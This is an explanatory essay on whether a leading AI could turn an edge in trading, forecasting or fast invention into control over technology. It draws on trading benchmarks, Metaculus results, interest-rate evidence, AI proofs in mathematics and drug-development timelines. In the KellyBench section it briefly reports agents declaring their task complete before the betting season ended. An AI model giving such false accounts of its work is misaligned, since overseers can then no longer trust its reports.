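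Even the choice of test days can affect an AI trader's score. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, from December 2026, describes AI agents that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. In 26 of 28 runs, the agents scored far better on randomly chosen days than on a private test. The gap was smaller when the test days were in chronological order. A likely reason is that neighbouring days resemble each other, so data from Monday and Wednesday gives an agent a good deal of information about Tuesday.

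### A season of football bets

In KellyBench, from April 2026, Grady and colleagues gave AI agents much more freedom. The agents bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. They could write code and build their own statistical models from decades of results and detailed player data. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny.

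Five models each played the season five times, and all of them lost money on average:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% |
| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% |

The bookmaker's 5.3% margin is part of the reason. A bettor who knew exactly as much as the bookmaker would lose about 5% of every pound staked. The models' probabilities were also less accurate than those implied by the odds. Grady and colleagues compared the two using a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, each scored worse than the odds by 0.016 per bet.

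Even a figure that small is ruinous under Kelly's growth formula. A gambler who staked the full Kelly amount on such probabilities would lose roughly 1.6% of his capital per bet, even without the bookmaker's margin. Over the 115 bets that GPT-5.4 placed on average, that compounds to a loss of about 84%. GPT-5.4 lost far less because it staked little. In one run it worked out that it had no reliable edge and switched to penny bets, which was probably the best decision any of the models made.

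Many of the other losses came from blunders. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating cautious Kelly stakes, never used it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In eight of the 25 runs, the model declared its task complete before the season ended. Agents that kept updating their methods lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for agents that never updated them. Newer models can work reliably for much longer, so they would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Avoiding such mistakes would reduce the losses, but to make a profit, a model would also need to forecast better than the bookmaker.

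Some evidence suggests that better forecasts were possible. Grady and colleagues drew up a 52-point list of good practices with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. Opus 4.6 scored highest on it, at just 26.5%. Its returns were higher in three extra runs when it could read the list. Giving it more than thirty research papers did not help, partly because it didn't read all of them thoroughly.

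### Contests with real money

In a live market test, the outcomes can't be in a model's training data, and the model can't look them up. But each day happens only once, so live tests tend to be short and nobody can repeat them.

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American research lab Nof1. Each model trades with real money and without human help, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In the first season, which ended in November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks.

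In a crypto trading contest among six AI models, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss, by OpenAI's model, at 63%. By ForkLog's figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

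Qwen's gain of 22% in two weeks is weak evidence of skill, because Qwen was one of six models in the contest. If six traders had no skill, and each had an even and independent chance of making a profit, at least one would make a profit 98% of the time. Nof1 did not present the season as proof of skill. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, it said that its goals were to find out how the models trade by default and to encourage more realistic tests, and that later seasons would have more statistical rigour. Eight models traded US shares in the next contest, which made it more likely that at least one would come out ahead by luck.

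The large losses are more informative. A trader that loses half its money in two weeks has almost certainly made bets much larger than any plausible edge could justify, which was also a common failure in KellyBench. Two weeks is far too short, however, to show that a model's forecasts were bad.

Among other contests, LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena send models live prices and news. StockBench uses past data, but only from the months after the models' training ended, so that the outcomes weren't in their training data. Wang notes that AI traders beat the market in many published results. An agent can do that in a rising market without skill at picking shares, by favouring the kinds of share that rise most.

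The tests are also too short. LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days. Suppose a trader beats the market by 10% a year on average, and luck typically moves its yearly result by 10% in either direction. Over 50 trading days, the expected gain is about 2%, but luck typically moves the result by about 4.5%. The expected gain would take about four years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, the usual standard for taking a result seriously. By then, the model would be out of date. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring thousands of separate decisions, as Wang did, or by running many copies that trade different things.

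### Bots catch up with professional forecasters

AI has done much better in contests that reward accurate probabilities instead of profits. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A negative score in the table means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score per question against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
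|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots were still far behind in mid-2025. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out anything like the earlier gaps. For the summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. The margin of error, worked out from that p-value, is about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better.

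The best individual forecasters are still people. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

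ForecastBench, another contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. Many of the questions come from these markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier round had a correlation of 0.994 with such prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the dispute. But the objection is serious for trading, because a bot that repeats the market price can score very well in a forecasting contest without making any money in the market.

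The results are much weaker when forecasts are compared with market prices. Most entries on ForecastBench have been less accurate than the market prices, and hardly any have clearly been more accurate. The human superforecasters are also only slightly more accurate than the prices.

Whether AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people is disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurately anyone can predict such events, and that people are already close to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, disagrees but concedes that it has no decisive refutation. If the trend at that time continued, bots would be well ahead of the best people within a year, so the prediction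 can soon be tested properly. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and the same limit applies to prices, AI could still make money by trading faster and more cheaply, but not by predicting prices much better than everyone else.

### From $35 to $2 million

Astral Codex Ten also passes on two claims of large profits. One startup founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The company FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to cancel out movements of the market as a whole. Nobody has published an audit of either claim, and the second could easily be luck.

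If the gain from $35 to $2 million is real, luck is a poor explanation for it. At fair odds, a gambler with no skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of making that much, whatever system he uses. Tens of thousands of people would have to try before one was likely to succeed.

The money doubled about every two weeks. If it had kept growing at that rate for another seven months, it would have passed $100 billion. The founder said this was impossible because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. This is how one would expect price impact and imitation to limit growth.

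Speed may have helped AI systems more than better judgement did. A skilled person might need several hours to find one mispriced bet and work out the odds, and can stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of bets a week. FutureSearch's system read more than 200 sources and answered a question about the future of the common cold in five minutes, for $8. Its answer was similar to a human superforecaster's.

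These systems are usually ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Metaculus once estimated that such a program helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Wang's traders had no such program, which is another reason not to treat their results as the limit of what AI can do in markets.

### What trading firms keep to themselves

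The people who know most about AI in trading have good reason not to talk about it, because a firm that published a working method would soon lose some of its profits to imitators. Public claims of profit therefore come mostly from people with something to sell, such as startups looking for customers, who have an incentive to announce a good run and not mention a bad one.

Trading firms are investing in AI. The hedge fund Bridgewater started a fund of about $2 billion in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning. Astral Codex Ten reports that Bridgewater also keeps trying to hire human superforecasters. Jane Street is building its own data centre. But such firms traded with computer models long before language models existed, so it's unclear from their spending how much of their profit comes from the newest AI.

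An AI developer could also trade with an unreleased model. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of those that Wang and Grady and colleagues tested, and the developers have even better ones. A small operation of this kind could stay secret for years.

An AI that made very large trading profits could not stay hidden. Anthropic, for example, has filed to sell shares to the public, and would have to include any large trading profits in its accounts. Other traders would also notice, because their profits would shrink. Jane Street's revenue was still rising in 2025, so at least until then, no hidden AI was taking most of the money that the best human firms make.

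## What interest rates and share prices say about a fast takeoff

As long as human investors direct most trading, prices reflect what they expect from AI. Interest rates are a good indicator of these expectations because a takeoff would change how much people gain by saving.

Someone who expects to be a hundred times richer in ten years, or who expects everyone to be dead by then, has little reason to save now. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this to argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected a takeoff soon, good or bad, because fewer would want to lend and more would want to borrow.

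The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the risk of dying), g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to being poor now and rich later. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5, and with 30% growth even a γ of 0.5 would give a real rate of 16%. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

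They also checked whether the formula's link appears in real data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Extinction has no such record, so they looked at people who expect to die early. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, for example, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it is only indirect evidence of how extinction risk would affect government bond prices.

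Chow and colleagues point out that their argument works the same way for fast and slow takeoffs. AI might become vastly superhuman in a month and then need ten years to build factories and test drugs. Interest rates would depend mainly on when people got richer, so even perfect prices could not show how long the takeoff had lasted.

### What a chance of takeoff would add

The 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. A mere chance of it adds much less. Money could become useless after extinction, or after such abundance that nobody needs more, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain. A lender who sees a 50% chance of either before a bond pays out will offer only about half as much for it. Spread over the life of the bond, the discount raises the yearly return, or yield, by these amounts:

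| Chance that money is useless when the bond pays out | Extra yearly return on a 10-year bond | On a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

Ten-year bonds are therefore a better test of short timelines than 30-year bonds. An extra 0.4 points on a 30-year bond's yield would be hard to notice among the other things that move interest rates.

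### Where real rates stand

The US 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In August, the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real rate of 2.973%, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) describes as the highest at such a sale since 2001.

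If AI alone explained the rise in the 10-year rate since 2022, the rise would correspond to about a 12% chance of money becoming useless within ten years. But heavy borrowing by companies and the US government is a more ordinary explanation, because lenders can charge higher rates when demand for loans is high. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was expected to run a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year. Companies can borrow to build data centres without expecting a takeoff, as long as they expect AI to be profitable.

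The economist Robin Brooks argues from data on saving and investment that the deficit matters far more to yields than the data centres do (*Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, 2026). Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Between February and early October, the 30-year yield before inflation rose by about one percentage point. If ING's estimate applies to that rise, AI added about 0.2 points. With γ at 1, investors therefore expect about 0.2 points more growth a year, compared with 28 points more under explosive growth.

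Interest rates show little sign that investors expect a takeoff soon. But rates can't rule one out, because too many other things affect them.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid this problem by looking at short periods. They studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Deficits and inflation also affect yields in those weeks, but they shouldn't push yields in the same direction around every release.

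Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If AI progress made people expect a takeoff, yields should have risen. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts on Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their date for general AI closer around the time of 17 of the releases, and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. Falls as large were rare around random dates from the same years. A stricter test gave a clear result for the three weeks on either side of a release, but not for the six weeks on either side.

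Taken literally, the formula implies that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by almost 1.5 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 3 points. It would be very strange for investors to conclude from three years of rapid AI progress that the economy would hardly grow. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

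Interest rates might not rise before a fast takeoff if most people don't expect to share the gains. With γ at 1, a person who expects their consumption to halve within ten years would accept a real return of about −6% a year, because they will need the savings badly. If such people buy most of the bonds, good news for AI companies can push rates down. Rich people also tend to save more of their income, so a boom that mainly enriches them could have the same effect.

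*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests another explanation, which is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This might be because people expect the gains from open models to be shared more widely, but it could also be due to chance in a small sample.

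The effect of unequal gains on interest rates depends on a model's assumptions. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before the takeoff because their wealth determines their share of the gains, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%. In a 2026 model by Maresca, AI can raise growth and lower rates. Chow and colleagues argue that unequal gains would only dampen the rise in rates, because rich people have more influence on prices. The fall in yields counts against their argument, at least for AI news of the size seen so far.

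New goods could also break the link between expected growth and interest rates. If AI invented a treatment that added fifty healthy years to a person's life but cost $1 million, many people would save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that growth of this kind might not raise rates at all, though a risk of extinction still would.

### Who would bet on it

A person who expects a takeoff can bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back later for less. Chow and colleagues estimated in a blog post that if investors were badly wrong about AI, the potential profit in US government bonds alone was easily $1 trillion.

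The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be decades before the bonds mature. But if they don't, the trader may face years of losses, and few clients would stay with a fund that lost money for that long. If the takeoff lasts only days, there may be no time to collect. The winnings would also be worthless after extinction and unnecessary in extreme abundance. The same outcomes that should make rates high therefore also give traders a reason not to bet on high rates.

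Markets have been slow to react to much simpler events. In 2020, US shares reached a record on 19 February, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of their value in about five weeks. In May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's shares rose 24% in a day when the company forecast far higher sales of AI chips than analysts had expected.

Bond investors have also been very wrong about interest rates themselves. The 30-year real rate fell to −0.44% in November 2021, according to *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Anyone who then bought a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays only at maturity would by now have lost more than half their money in real terms. A bet on higher rates made in early 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their post, would have done well, but apparently more because of government borrowing than AI.

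### Forecasters were too slow as well

Investors might still be right about AI if well-informed people outside the markets agreed with them and had a good record. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

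Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but often too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

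Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for most other tests were fairly close, though the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Forecasters seem to do much better a year ahead than further out, but bond prices depend on longer-range forecasts.

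Todd's comparison makes it easier to believe that investors are underestimating AI too. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Interest rates depend on how much people can consume, not on test scores, so an investor could have known every FrontierMath result in advance and still had no reason to sell bonds.

### The fall in AI shares

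Shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

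When the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Investors could have all these worries and still expect fast AI progress. A company can build better AI every month and still lose money if its rivals do the same and prices fall. Slower construction would delay the hardware loop but have much less effect on the software loop. That same day, METR published its finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

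Even a correct forecast of a takeoff could push share prices down by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only 45 cents at 31%, so the profit would have to be more than 120 times as large to be worth the same. Shares would also lose their value if everyone died. Because even a good takeoff could move share prices either way, Chow and colleagues consider them a worse guide to AI timelines than interest rates.

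The fall in AI shares is more useful as evidence about bonds. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls it a natural experiment. If the AI boom had been keeping long-term yields high, they should have dropped along with AI shares, but they hardly moved that week. By 23 November, the 30-year yield was only 0.014 percentage points lower than at the start of the month, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). This fits Brooks's view that deficits are the main cause of high yields, though many other things happened in those weeks.

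### Trusting prices and expecting to beat them

Using market prices to forecast AI is in tension with expecting AI to get rich in markets, because an AI can make a fortune by trading only if prices contain large mistakes. Anyone who expects this has less reason to treat today's interest rates as the best forecast of a takeoff, since investors could also be wrong about its date. If investors have already judged AI correctly, as some believe, those believers should doubt that a better forecaster would find much to correct.

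The two views can be combined, because markets may price some things much better than others. Share prices adjust to earnings news within about an hour, and traders learn quickly whether they were right. They can't get that kind of practice with an event that has never happened. An AI might well struggle to beat the market on next week's share prices but still see that 10-year interest rates were badly wrong. Like a human trader, though, it would have to wait for everyone else to notice before it made money.

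## How fast AI can invent

The argument's fourth premise is that a leading AI could turn its lead into control over technology. To do that, it would have to invent much faster than everyone else. Whether it could depends on what an invention needs besides thought. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a new program within hours, but it takes longer to find out whether a drug is safe or how a battery will age.

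### A thousand years of work in four days

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion could break down under these equations. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

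According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the agents on 1 September to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups tried to prove and disprove that fluid motion always stays smooth. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and shared the best ideas from each group with the others. About 10,000 agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. Writing and checking it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours.

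Credit is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of a method he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies the accusation.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Chan and colleagues counted 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. By that measure, the agents did about 260,000 days of work, or roughly a thousand years for one person. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which is more than the $1 million prize that the company does not intend to claim.

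A month later, OpenAI was getting results far more cheaply. On 6 October it released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an average of three hours of compute per result, which it very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success cost about eleven times that, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a month or two. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results by 10 October.

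One of the October papers proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers. Alpöge and Anthropic proved all of it in November. Soon afterwards, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this already felt like last week's news.

### Faster algorithms that save hardly any time

The October release also included new algorithms, which sound closer to practical inventions. One computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs inside every MRI scanner and mobile phone. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's first improvement was tiny, but on 24 November it proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N in the usual theoretical model, which counts only how often the algorithm combines two numbers. An outside blogger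 rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof of this result within a day.

Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* why scanners and phones will keep using the FFT. With a million samples, a perfect version of the new method would cut the number of operations by a factor of only four or five, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is roughly 20 and the square root of 20 is roughly 4.5. The theoretical model also ignores the time a computer spends moving data, which makes up most of the running time in practice.

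The gain for multiplying whole numbers is even smaller. Most experts believed that nobody could beat n log n operations for numbers with n digits. OpenAI's algorithm does so by lowering the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 2^(−182). Multiplying numbers with a trillion binary digits takes about 40 trillion operations, and the algorithm reduces that by less than one part in 10^54, which is far less than a single operation. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls it an enormous theoretical advance, because the previous improvements were far smaller. Harvey, who helped invent the previous fastest method, found the new result plausible after two weeks of hard work, but knew of no Lean proof at the time.

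For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the calculation inside an AI model, the operations grow as a power of the matrix size. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the history of the best known exponent:

| Year | Best known exponent |
|---|---|
| Traditional method | 3 |
| 1969 | 2.807 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 |
| August 2026 (Google DeepMind's AI) | 2.37118 |
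| October 2026 (OpenAI's AI) | 2.25 |

In one step, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent more than twenty times as much as people had in the 34 years after 1990. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25, so no one can lower it further.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, but expected some once mathematicians understood the ideas. That could take a while, since Harvey understood only a small part of the multiplication paper after two weeks. Claude Fable 5.1, however, seemed to understand all of it within minutes. If AI can also find the uses, the time people need to understand the ideas may not delay them much.

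### Shorter walks in a warehouse

Some less famous work by AI is already in use. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves programs by trial and error. A language model proposes changes, and an automatic test runs and scores each new program (Google DeepMind, 2025). The system uses the scores to choose which programs to build on.

The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan the routes workers take to collect orders in a Polish warehouse. InfoQ (2026) reports that the new routes were 10.4% shorter than the old ones, which the company had already optimised. According to Google Cloud, the pilot is now in regular production. The new routes required no construction because the workers and shelves were already in place.

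The figure comes from Google's own announcement, but an independent developer has found larger gains on other software. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) used AI agents to make programs 2 to 20 times as fast, and published the prompts and measurements.

Even software has to be tested, though. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 attempts by AI agents to speed up open-source programs with 1,130 by people. The projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents have investigated 1,700 slowdowns and found the causes of 600, but that engineers still approve every change. Such a review might take hours or days, so it would hardly slow a takeoff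 that lasted months.

### A drug and a battery

Drugs take much longer. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose what the drug should act on in the body and to design the molecule. The company has said this took about 18 months, compared with the three years or more it often takes. It had the molecule by early 2021.

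Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the drug's last major stage of testing in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Getting from the molecule to that first dose took about five and a half years. A Phase III trial takes another one to four years, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and regulators then need time to review the results. If everything goes well, rentosertib will have taken roughly nine to twelve years from idea to approval, and AI will have shortened the process by perhaps two or three years.

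By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverers also relied on physics simulations, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug.

Software can speed up the search for new materials, but the search can be a small part of the time needed to develop one. In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced a new material for batteries that could use much less lithium. Their software narrowed more than 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. That was only about 1% of the almost nine months between the start of the project and a working prototype.

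After building a prototype battery, a manufacturer still has to find out how it ages and whether it can catch fire, then secure suppliers and set up a production line. In 2011, the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Even if AI makes the search for a material almost instant, the rest of the process can still take most of that time.

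### What instant thinking would save

Suppose an invention takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for testing and building. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would save two years. Halving the time for testing and building would save four, even if people did all the thinking at their usual speed.

Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials all take time. But the eight years could shrink, because a better inventor would also look for ways to test faster.

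Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much time people can save by running steps in parallel. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Testing still took more than 99% of that time, but it took months instead of the usual years because the company overlapped the trials and started manufacturing before it had the results, with governments paying for much of the risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that a trial with 30,000 volunteers could show within months who was protected. Trials of a treatment for a lung disease that worsens over years would take longer, however many ran at once.

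AI could also choose candidates that fail less often. AIAIAI.FYI cites FDA figures showing that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III, so about one in sixteen passes all three. If AI doubled the Phase II pass rate, about one in eight would. The trials of a successful drug would take as long as before, but a company would waste fewer years on drugs that don't work. Rentosertib has got further than most AI-designed drugs, but others have failed in Phase I and Phase II, so it is too early to know how much AI improves the odds.

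Better simulation could replace some tests. Aircraft designers already use computer models of airflow to reject bad wings without building them. This works because they know the equations and can solve them accurately enough. Nobody has equations for a whole human body, and AI would need a lot of experimental data to learn a good model of one. Regulators would probably also want the model to predict the results of many real trials correctly before they let it replace a trial.

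Robot laboratories can run experiments day and night, which helps most when each experiment is short. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists then argued that none of the materials was new, because the software had misread some of the results and other materials were already known. Better AI could fix the analysis, but it could not make a ten-year ageing test finish in a week. Engineers can sometimes get a rough answer sooner by wearing a material out faster with heat or heavy use.

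An AI that thinks instantly could also work on a thousand inventions at once. In the ten-year example, it would have nothing to sell for eight years and then a thousand products. If these were drugs, it might run out of patients for trials. Phase III trials enrol 300 to 3,000 people each, so a thousand trials would need between 300,000 and 3 million. The AI's owner would also need laboratories, factories and doctors to carry out the tests, and others own or employ almost all of these.

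### Months for software, years for drugs

How quickly a fast inventor could transform an industry depends mostly on whether customers can use the invention with their existing equipment and on how long it takes to find out whether it works. The times below are rough guesses for an AI that thinks almost instantly and has plenty of money, but must use today's factories and follow today's rules.

| Industry | Main work left after the idea | Time until large changes |
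|---|---|---|
| Software, online services and route planning | Automatic tests and a short review | Weeks to months |
| Films, games and graphic design | Finding an audience | Months |
| Simple goods that existing factories can make | Prototypes, tools and distribution | 1–2 years |
| Computer chips | Manufacturing | About 2 years |
| Batteries and other new materials | Ageing tests, suppliers and factories | 3–10 years |
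| Drugs for long-term diseases | Trials in people and regulatory approval | 5–10 years |

An emergency could shorten the times in the last rows, as one did for vaccines. Harmful inventions may arrive before the protection against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

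If a takeoff lasted three months, only the first two rows would change much before it ended. An owner could start drug trials and battery tests during those months, but by the time they finished, the AI that produced the designs would be very outdated. A newer AI might have found better designs long before then, but those would need their own tests from the beginning.

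## What patents could give a system that out-invents everyone

To control a technology, an inventor has to keep other people from using it, usually with a patent. A US patent generally lasts for up to 20 years, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 20 years normally start when the inventor files the application, so the longer the application is pending, the shorter the protection.

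A patent is valid only in the country or region that granted it. A company that patents a new battery only in the United States can keep copies out of the American market, but it can't stop a Chinese factory from making and selling the battery in China. A patent also doesn't give its owner permission to sell the invention. The owner of a drug patent still needs a regulator's approval, and may need a licence from whoever holds a patent on an ingredient.

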